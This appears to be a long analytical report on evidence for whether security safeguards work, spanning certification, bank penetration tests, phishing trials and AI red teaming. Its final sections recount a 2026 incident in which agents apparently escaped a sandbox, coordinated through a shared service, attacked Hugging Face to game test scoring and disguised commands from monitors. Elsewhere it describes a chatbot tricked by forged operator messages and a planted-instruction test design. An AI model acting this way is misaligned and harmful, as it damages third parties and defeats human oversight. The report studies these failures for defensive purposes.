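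The number of claims may also be small. About 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, and 55% of the users surveyed said they had taken the insurance, which suggests roughly 17,000 policies. If 0.12% of them would claim in a year without certification, which is the overall rate one American insurer reported for its customers, there would be about 21 claims. An 80% reduction would leave four and a 92% reduction would leave two, so a couple of claims could account for the whole improvement from 80% to 92%. The true claim rate could easily be ten times higher, but nobody can check that from percentages without counts.

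A better study would follow organisations from before they certify to some time afterwards. The consultants considered this but instead surveyed certified and uncertified organisations, partly because a survey was quicker. The survey relied mostly on opinions, because few organisations suffer attacks often enough to show a trend and some do not disclose them. Among users of the scheme, 91% said it had made them more confident that they were protected. But organisations that had never certified were similarly confident, which the consultants attributed to overconfidence.

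The evaluation also repeats an older result, that the five groups of controls deal with 99% of internet-based weaknesses. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, trace this to a study in which researchers invented four company networks and drew 200 known software flaws at random. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 flaws that could have affected these companies. This figure describes theoretical security, because the calculation assumes that companies install security updates promptly, which many real ones don't, and gives every flaw equal weight, although attackers only ever use about 5% of flaws.

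The scheme probably helps somewhat, because up-to-date software and closed accounts stop crude attacks. Its designers never meant it to stop sophisticated ones. The size of the benefit is unknown. Low uptake also limits the national effect. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that in early 2024 fewer than 1% of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate.

### Which measures go with fewer incidents?

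Woods and Seymour collected 18 studies, seven academic and eleven from industry, that compared organisations' security measures with later outcomes such as infections, break-ins or insurance claims. Across these studies, reducing the number of ways into a network was the most effective measure, followed by installing security updates quickly.

The clearest ranking of security controls comes from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared organisations' answers to a questionnaire on eleven controls with their insurance claims. Organisations that "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The next highest figures were 2.92 for controlling administrators' accounts and 2.23 for monitoring individual machines. The figure for training staff was 1.76.

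Multi-factor authentication came last, at 1.44. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and appears on most checklists. In Microsoft's study of accounts on its own service, it reduced the risk of a break-in by 99%. Both results can be right. If a company protects 95% of its accounts this way, an attacker can look for one of the others. Marsh's clients may also be larger companies that attract more capable attackers. Either way, someone who ticks a box for multi-factor authentication has learned little about the company.

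Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a security measure matters more than whether it has it. Their evidence is mostly correlational. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims that used multi-factor authentication paid the attackers to unlock their files, compared with 81% of those that didn't use it. An extra login step can't restore locked files, so this is probably because well-run organisations tend to have both multi-factor authentication and good ways to recover. If so, some of the benefit attributed to any single control comes from good management in general. Comparisons can also make security measures look less effective than they are. Banks invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks, because criminals want what they have.

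An organization's size may outweigh every other factor. Among companies that host websites, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Most of the research also relies on measures that outsiders can detect over the internet, so a control may be missing from the ranking only because it is hard to observe.

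Insurers have a commercial interest in this subject, and Woods and Seymour were both affiliated with the cyber insurer Coalition, whose data they use. They find it reassuring that the best-performing measures are routine maintenance rather than products for sale, which seems fair.

Woods and Seymour also argue that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. The evidence doesn't quite support this. One survey in their collection found that 42% of organisations with six simple controls reported an attack in the past year, compared with 80% of those without. That comparison is also affected by selection bias, but it is hardly evidence against requiring the controls. Requirements can also cover how a control is carried out. Cafcass, an English family-court service with a Cyber Essentials certificate, now installs security updates within 14 days. An auditor can check that deadline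 in the records, and the speed of updates is one of the better predictors of security problems. Woods and Seymour would reply that a fixed deadline makes companies hurry to fix thousands of flaws that no attacker will use.

These studies cover ordinary company networks, so they can't show which safeguards work best for AI agents. The finding about multi-factor authentication is still a warning for anyone listing safeguards for agents, because approval prompts also seem excellent in theory but depend on consistent use.

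### Copying what other companies do

Some lists, such as the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), are based on observing what security teams do and don't prescribe what they should do. BSIMM assessors interview the people responsible for software security at a company and record which of more than a hundred activities they carry out. The company can then compare itself with the other participants.

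This avoids having a committee invent requirements that nobody can follow. A new security manager also learns what experienced teams spend their time on. In *No Security Meter for AI*, the abstract of a talk planned for November, McGraw (2026) calls BSIMM a de facto standard and thinks a similar effort would probably work for AI. However, he denies that any such process measures security. He helped create BSIMM, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

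A common security practice may still be useless. Most of the agent products that Wang and colleagues examined relied at least partly on approval prompts. A survey of industry practice would have recorded these prompts as normal, and a company copying its competitors would have adopted them. Such surveys provide evidence about security only when someone also records how often the companies suffer incidents.

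### LiteLLM and Delve

In March 2026 attackers compromised a software package belonging to LiteLLM, a company whose product gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. TechInformed reports that two malicious versions, published on 24 March, searched users' machines for passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside address. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. A week later, developers were downloading the package about 3.5 million times a day. At that rate, there would be nearly 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older versions. An outside researcher noticed the attack because a bug in the malicious code crashed a computer.

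LiteLLM said on its website that it had a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. TechCrunch then reported that the compliance start-up Delve had handled the certification. According to Inc., an anonymous post had already accused Delve of generating identical audit reports, inventing evidence of security controls and using unaccredited firms to certify its customers. Delve disputed this, saying that independent auditors issue the final reports, that it does not fake evidence, and that the reports looked alike because the industry uses standard templates. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* described the dispute as unresolved.

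The accusation against Delve and the attack on LiteLLM are separate events. The reports don't establish that one caused the other, or that LiteLLM's own audit evidence was false. Most of what is known about the attack comes from LiteLLM. The company said that somebody else had compromised Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically when LiteLLM prepared its software for release, and that the attackers got in through it. LiteLLM's release process kept permanent passwords where the scanner could reach them and accepted new versions of the scanner without checking them.

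An honest auditor might have missed this too. Scanning software for weaknesses is a standard requirement, and LiteLLM did it, so an auditor asking whether the company had a scanner would have recorded a yes. But the attackers got in through that scanner. If the auditor's checklist had included a question about what the scanner could access, the auditor might have found the exposed passwords.

An audit could also have missed the problem because of its scope. LiteLLM said its hosted service was unaffected because it didn't use the compromised package. An audit report limited to that service could have been accurate without covering the package that developers were installing. Mondaq advises customers to check a SOC 2 report's scope and dates, ask what has changed since, and find out who did the audit and whether that firm had a conflict of interest. It also suggests being curious when an auditor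 finds no incidents across dozens of clients.

LiteLLM responded by promising new SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 assessments with a different compliance company and independent auditors. It also paused releases and changed parts of its release process. Those changes are more likely than a new certificate to prevent a repeat of the attack.

### Grading what AI companies promise

Several leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they identify serious risks from their models and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these in December 2025. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

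These scores measure a company's documented commitments, not its safety. Stelling and colleagues list among their limitations that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does, and that they graded whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. A company that copied the strongest commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without changing anything in operation.

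The grading is most useful for identifying which commitments an auditor could check. If a company promises to pause development when a model reaches a defined level of ability, an outsider can later check whether it did. Many frameworks instead say that the company "may consider" such a step, and no evidence could show that it broke this promise. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Reading the documents is the right way to make these findings about accountability.

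The criteria are open to argument. All the graders worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and one had led the earlier work on which the criteria are based. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a reader who prefers other criteria can check the quotations and regrade the documents, which isn't possible with a confidential audit report.

### What the rules ask for

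Some governments now attach legal consequences to these documents. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law holds each company to its own promises, so an audit poses little risk to a developer that promises little. It doesn't require proof that the promised safeguards work.

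Another Californian bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of people who audit AI systems and a way to report their misconduct. This addresses the kind of problem that Delve's accusers alleged. But a register doesn't determine what evidence auditors collect, so an honest, registered auditor can still check only that policies exist.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company could have all three without anyone measuring how many attacks its safeguards stop. The auditor could measure this, but the accord isn't legally enforceable, so whether that happens depends largely on what each company hires its auditor to do.

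The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring evidence that security measures work. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by attacking them, and must report serious incidents. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. If a company's documents are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.

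Even so, this is mainly a power to test models, so it wouldn't cover the settings and staff of a company that uses one, such as the sales office with the customer list.

Methods for auditing AI security are unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important work in AI security, with help from more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research. Developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh, and developing permission rules for agents came third. That order seems right, since an auditor needs rules to check an agent against. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits.

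## How is a working organisation tested, people included?

Banks have the most developed method of testing an organisation while it is working. In what regulators call a *threat-led penetration test*, a hired team attacks the live business for about three months, using the methods of criminals or foreign spies who might target it, and almost nobody inside the bank knows. The test covers the staff, the procedures and the response to an attack in progress, as well as the technical weaknesses that an ordinary penetration test looks for, often in a single system.

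British regulators run such tests under the CBEST programme. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published their own framework in May 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* web page. Authorities can choose whether to adopt it, but an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), now makes similar tests compulsory for important financial companies. The largest banks must be tested at least every three years, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

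### Attacking a bank in secret

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed EU rules. A bank first forms a small control team, which gives the test a code name and keeps it secret from everyone else, including the security staff. If those staff knew about the test, they would probably be more alert than on a normal day, and the result would overstate the bank's security. The players of the browser game had the same advantage when they caught 66% of an agent's dangerous commands.

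The control team picks the functions whose failure would do the most damage, such as payments, and lists the systems behind them. For each system it sets at least one "flag", a goal for the attackers, such as reading confidential data or stopping a service. An outside intelligence firm spends about four weeks working out who might attack the bank and what they could find out beforehand, including leaked passwords and whatever employees have posted online. The control team chooses at least three attack scenarios from the firm's proposals.

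The testers then attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks. They may trick an employee into giving them access, move from that person's computer to more valuable ones, and try to reach the flags. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to the internal network, so that they don't spend the remaining weeks trying to get in.

A leg-up changes what a test measures. If the testers can't get in from outside, are given an employee's login and then reach the payment system, they have measured how well the bank resists somebody who is already inside. To estimate the chance of a complete attack, one would have to multiply the chance of success from inside by the chance of getting in, which is probably fairly low because the testers failed to do it. The testers must list every leg-up in their report, and anyone who quotes the flags without the leg-ups will make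 the bank look weaker than it is.

When the attack is over, the control team tells the security staff what happened. The testers report within four weeks. Within ten weeks, the defenders list which of the testers' actions they detected, with the matching log entries, and the two sides replay the attack together. They can also try variations they had no time for earlier. The bank must then write a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the fix, the expected completion date and the people responsible.

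Attacking live systems can crash them or destroy data, so the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) tells banks to make sure beforehand that they can restore the systems from backups. The control team can halt the test at any moment. Contracts forbid the testers from blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. The test therefore leaves out some methods that criminals use, but it would be hard to justify frightening employees to make an exercise more realistic.

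Secrecy also keeps the test from covering the later stages of a response. If an employee notices the attack and wants to call the police, someone in the control team has to intervene quietly. The exercise can therefore show whether staff raise the alarm inside the bank, but it reveals little about how well the bank would work with the police or warn other companies.

### Which numbers result?

The EU rules require the testers to report which flags they reached and which they didn't, and the defenders to report what they detected at each step. They don't require a figure for the time to detection or the time to containment. The dates in the two reports and the logs should usually be enough to calculate both:

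time to detection = when someone recognises the attack − when the attack begins

time to containment = when the attackers lose their access − when the attack begins

Suppose testers enter a bank's network on day 1 and reach the payment system on day 18. An analyst recognises the attack on day 25, and the bank shuts the testers out on day 27. The time to detection is 24 days and the time to containment is 26. A report that recorded only "attack detected" would be falsely reassuring, because the testers had been in the payment system for a week before anyone noticed. As with the guards at a nuclear site, these times matter only in comparison with how long the attacker needs.

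It also matters how the bank noticed the testers. If an automatic alert led the analyst to them, the bank can expect to catch a similar attack. But if a payments clerk happened to mention a strange phone call to a friend in the security team, the bank was lucky, and the same attack might succeed next month.

These tests don't give a rate of successful attacks. With only three scenarios, even a bank that defeats all of them might lose to as many as 63% of similar attacks (the upper 95% confidence limit). The scenarios also aren't a random sample of attacks, because the control team chooses them to be plausible and severe. The tests are much better at proving that a route to the payment system exists.

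The ECB's framework has no pass mark, and it encourages separating the officials who oversee a test from those who supervise the bank. Both choices make it easier for the bank to be honest about what went wrong. But the public learns very little, because individual results stay confidential.

Britain publishes an annual summary of such tests without naming the companies tested. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The summary doesn't count failed tactics, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Its descriptions of the weaknesses are more useful. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some companies had tuned their monitoring so badly that they were less able to spot an attack in its early stages.

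The same companies had graded their own use of intelligence about attackers, and scored above target in every area. The Bank of England took the highest of these scores as a sign of well-established processes for detecting and analysing threats, although it had listed failures of detection a few pages earlier. Both findings may be accurate, but self-assessment can't replace the test, because a company can know about attackers in general and still fail to notice one in its network.

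Carl Hunt, a consultant quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, found it striking that so many of the weaknesses had lasted for years. The repairs may still work, because the summaries may cover different companies each year. To find out, regulators would have to repeat an attack on the same company after it had finished its repairs.

### Guards who know and screeners who don't

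American nuclear power plants undergo a more physical version of this test. At least once every three years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a team of mock attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers that register hits. The guards know roughly when to expect the attack, partly because the plant must keep other guards on duty with real ammunition in case of a real attack during the exercise.

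An exercise like this is a reasonable test of whether the guards can win a fight, but a poor test of whether they would notice intruders on an ordinary night. In the terms used for guarded sites, it measures neutralisation better than interruption.

The attackers' plan in a security test has to stay secret, even when the date can't. In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, defeated all four mock attacks in an exercise, although computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two. The Department of Energy's inspector general reported in 2004 that guards had seen the simulations beforehand, so the result didn't show how they would do against intruders whose plans they didn't know. The result looked suspicious only because it contradicted a prediction, which is a good reason to write one down before any security test.

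Independence has been a problem at the power plants too. In 2004 the industry hired Wackenhut, a security company that also supplied the guards at many of the plants, to manage the mock attackers. Even if everyone behaved honestly, the company had an interest in its guards doing well.

Unlike the nuclear exercises, covert tests at American airports took staff by surprise. ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints 70 times and had succeeded 67 times. The screeners caught 4.3% of the attempts. Sampling error can't explain such a poor result, since the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 88% to 99%.

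In one case, an investigator set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Someone who tested only the scanner would have counted the alarm as a success. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, replaced its acting head after the report.

The 67 successes don't show why the screeners failed. Like Anthropic's paid testers, the screeners may not have been expecting anything dangerous. They may also have been tired, badly trained or short of time, or the investigators may have been unusually good at hiding things. The findings reached the public through a leak, and most details stayed secret, so it isn't clear how closely the attempts resembled what a terrorist would try. The agency also couldn't learn what to change from the 96% rate alone. It would have needed a comparison, for example between screeners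 using the usual procedure and screeners using a new one.

### A test with a control group

The best-designed of these experiments was about phishing, in which an attacker sends an e-mail that tricks the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing e-mails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps in a study of more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system.

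Over eight months, the hospital sent out ten different fake e-mails, and each employee received about one a month. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole study. In four groups, employees who clicked received a lesson. The lessons varied by group in whether they were interactive and whether they discussed the e-mail the person had fallen for. In the fifth group, the control, employees who clicked saw only an ordinary error page.

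Trained employees clicked on phishing e-mails slightly less often than the control group. Ho and colleagues put the difference at 2 percentage points in their introduction, and Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reports 1.7 from a conference talk by two of the researchers. The difference is statistically significant but has little practical value. If 10% of untrained employees and 8.3% of trained ones click on a typical phishing e-mail, a criminal who e-mails 20 employees has an 88% chance of at least one click without the training and an 82% chance with it.

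The control group was essential because the e-mails varied so much in how convincing they were. The least convincing fooled 1% to 2% of employees, and the most convincing fooled over 30%. A company that sends a convincing e-mail in January and an unconvincing one in June will see its failure rate fall sharply, and may well credit the training even if it had no effect. Ho and colleagues note that some earlier studies with encouraging results had no true control group.

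A company of ordinary size couldn't have reliably detected the effect. It would need about 4,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between click rates of 10% and 8.3% with a single e-mail.

The researchers also recorded how people used the lessons, which explains much of the result. Only about 10% of employees clicked on a typical fake e-mail, so the other 90% were not shown a lesson. More than half of the people who saw a lesson left within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of the lessons. Employees who completed the interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click the next time. But people who finish a lesson they could have closed are probably more careful to begin with, so the lesson may account for little of that difference.

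The training usually works in laboratories, where participants sit through it. The San Diego trial measured its effectiveness in ordinary work, where many people close the training page immediately.

The trial covered only one organisation and used lessons from one supplier, although an earlier experiment with 14,000 employees elsewhere found no benefit either, and even some harm. The trial also counted clicks as failures, but an employee who clicks, realises the mistake and phones the security team within a minute may help the hospital more than one who deletes the e-mail and tells nobody.

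Fake phishing e-mails also deceive staff repeatedly, which can cause stress and make people tired of warnings. In other studies, employees who volunteered for interviews mostly approved of the exercises, but those who resented them may have been less likely to volunteer. Deceiving people is easier to justify when the test is a proper experiment, because the employer then learns whether the training is worth continuing.

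### Testing AI applications

AI companies borrowed the term "red team" from the armed forces and computer security, but their exercises are usually much narrower than a bank's. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most of these exercises look for flaws in a model and neglect how it interacts with its users and surroundings. They propose that red teams examine the whole life of a system, from the decision to build it to its retirement. For a system in use, this includes asking whether staff receive so many false alarms that they overlook a real one, and whether a response plan written for ordinary computer failures makes sense when an AI system goes wrong.

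Their argument rests on other people's observations of the field, not on a count of exercises, but it agrees with the advice that professional testers give. In *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, Harguess and Ward (2025) write that penetration tests of AI systems usually take place on a copy of the system and often leave out attempts to deceive staff. They work for a security firm and describe this as normal practice. Using a copy is sensible, because a test on the live system could corrupt the model or expose users' data. But nobody depends on the copy for their work, so the test can't show how, for example, a sales assistant responds after already clicking "allow" forty times.

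Testing a whole application, even without its users, is a clear improvement on testing the model alone. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (2026), by Daniels and Muneer of Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, describes an attack on a bank's chatbot before its release. The team found an exposed connection that let them take control of the database server. They also found that the user's browser sent the conversation history back to the bank with each message, in an easily edited form. They added fake messages that appeared to come from the system's operators, and the model treated them as genuine, so the team could make unauthorised changes to accounts.

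A test limited to the chat window would probably have missed this flaw. The model's training mattered less than the bank's decision to accept the customer's copy of the conversation, which ordinary software engineering can fix. For example, the bank can cryptographically sign the history and reject any altered version. Daniels and Muneer are advertising a service, and one case doesn't show how common such flaws are. The chatbot wasn't in use yet, so the exercise couldn't measure whether anyone at the bank would have noticed the attack.

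Google describes a broader programme for its own AI products in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025). It says its red teams work alongside the people who track software flaws, watch for attacks and study attackers, to check that safeguards keep working after release. This is close to the division of labour in a bank's test, but Google is describing its own work, whereas a European bank has to satisfy an outside authority before it gets a certificate for the test.

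A company could apply the banks' method to an AI agent. The sales office with the customer list could have a small control team that keeps the test secret from the sales staff and the people who read the alerts. The control team would replace the list with invented customers, so that a successful attack would harm nobody. With the supplier's permission, testers would then plant an instruction on the supplier's web page telling the agent to e-mail the list to an address they control. They would record whether the model followed the instruction, whether the setting blocked the e-mail, whether the assistant approved it, and how long somebody took to read the alert.

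One such attack would reveal a weakness but couldn't show which of two remedies works better. The company could test a redesigned approval prompt by using a control group, as the phishing trial did. It would randomly give half of its staff the new prompt, and at some point show everyone one dangerous-looking request that does nothing if they approve it. If staff catch 14% of these requests with the old prompt and would catch 28% with the new one, about 130 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A large company could manage that in a week, but an office of ten people would have to rely on somebody else's experiment.

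Keeping the results current would be harder. A European bank may spend six months preparing for a test, a month on intelligence, three months under attack and more than four months on reports and repair plans. In that time, an agent's maker might change the agent's model and default settings several times. Companies that use agents would probably get more from small secret tests every few weeks, with an occasional full exercise to find attack routes nobody had thought of.

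In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme meant to bring ordinary users into AI testing. Evaluators test what the model can do, red teams try to make the application break its rules, and in field tests people use it as they normally would. In one trial task, the application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for keeping information from people who shouldn't have it.

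ARIA's main attraction is that the same application goes through all three tests. If it does not disclose secret information in the model test but does disclose it to ordinary users, the difference directly measures how misleading the model test can be. But the programme mainly concerns the application and its users, so such a field test leaves out the operators.

### Letting outsiders in

Banks can hire attackers to test their security, but a regulator approves the plan and can refuse to certify the test. AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what outsiders may examine. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unpublished material so that METR could review part of a risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

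METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

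The review shows that an outsider with access can find mistakes that the company missed, and can publish them. But METR judged a written argument about what a model could do, and nobody tested whether Anthropic's staff would notice an agent misbehaving, so the review was very different from a threat-led test. Anthropic also chose which documents to share, so the review can't rule out problems in the others.

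On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. The accord the companies signed with President Trump later that month covers an external auditor, who need not be on the premises. The reported promises don't specify what the evaluators will be able to see, whether they can test without warning, or who decides what they publish.

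An evaluator who works in the building every day could see settings that change between formal audits and hear about mistakes that are never reported. But they would also make friends there, come to depend on the company's goodwill and get used to its habits. The EU's bank rules deal with a similar problem by requiring outside testers for at least every third test, and the ECB doesn't let the largest banks use their own staff as testers.

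The bank tests also suggest what an embedded evaluator should be able to do. With the agreement of two or three senior people, the evaluator could have an agent attempt something forbidden but harmless on an ordinary working day, and time how long a person takes to notice and stop it. If the company insists on telling the security team beforehand, the evaluator will learn only how fast the team can respond when it expects an attack.

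## What did the incidents of 2026 show about safeguards in operation?

Several AI companies went through an unplanned version of such a test in 2026, when their agents got into other organisations' computers. The companies and their victims have published some of the dates when people noticed the intrusions, stopped the agents and told those affected. An incident tests everything at once, including the monitoring software and the staff on call. But an incident is not a designed experiment, and most of the evidence comes from the companies whose safeguards failed.

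### Before the attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents it tested were based on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model. As OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Protection depended on the *sandbox*, an isolated environment where each agent was supposed to work without reaching the internet or other agents.

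Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI made an exception to their isolation and let them fetch it from a shared internal service. Many agents used the same login for this service, which wasn't built to hide one user's activity from another. Agents began leaving each other messages there, and some eventually reached the internet.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring program.

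OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the shared service made it unavailable, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

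The alert on 27 June came within about a day of the agents taking that control, but the people who received the alert let the run continue, and the agents kept control for another eight days. Measuring only the time to detection would make the response look quick, but containment took about nine days.

OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It says the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Some of their colleagues had known about the board for weeks. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The repair stopped three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but agents found another way onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

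The slow response may also have affected the model. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting round restrictions, and that they probed their surroundings more as training went on. The agents that started the new message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while agents were using the old board. If staff had stopped the behaviour in May, the model might have had less practice at it.

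According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight does make the on-call staff look worse, because the published timeline includes the alerts before a serious attack but not the other alerts they received that month, most of which may have been harmless. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for the decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after responders had found agents in control of a shared service.

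### The victim noticed first

The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort real warnings from routine noise, and several warnings taken together revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, according to an account on Dubach's website. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 58 hours passed between the first confirmed leak from the production systems and the last of those actions. Among other repairs, Hugging Face made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

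Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because agents were also attacking OpenAI. An alert about that activity came on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

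AI safeguards also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it had to use an open model on its own machines. A test that counted refused hacking requests as successes might well have counted each of these refusals too.

### How much did outsiders check?

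Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. It set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their findings. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

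Their investigation covers the agents' behaviour, but not how OpenAI's staff detected the problem, how they responded or what they repaired. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the account of who noticed what inside the company still comes mostly from OpenAI.

The agents' records also call for some caution. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had disguised a command as a different one in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded a misleading command, but a person reading such a log would still misunderstand what the agent had done.

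Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for letting them in early. They also admit that their concern not to discourage other companies from doing the same influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Such access would provide better evidence about the response, because an outsider could interview the staff who decided on 27 June to let the run continue.

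### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI removed the shared software service from the research environment, restricted outgoing connections and put stronger barriers around each agent. It also extended a monitoring system that examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

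This rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June by making stopping the default. The timing of the attack suggests how much it might help. Agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak, so a response that took an hour would not have prevented that. But they didn't run their first command on Hugging Face's machines for another 11 hours, so a pause after one hour would have come well before it.

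OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this attack, so detecting the same attack is an easy test. The claim also covers only detection. The monitoring in use on 27 June had raised an alert too, and an earlier alert in July would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

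OpenAI makes similar claims for the safeguards its customers get. In preliminary experiments, a model that reviews agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tested. The software and instructions that customers use could reduce agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. These safeguards gave no protection in July because they were switched off. The claims may be right, but OpenAI is measuring its own products, and it would also need to report the false alarm rate.

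OpenAI's "Changes made" sections also list tools that are still in development, including one to halt a given type of test across the whole company. Auditors should count these as plans.

### The Medicare portal

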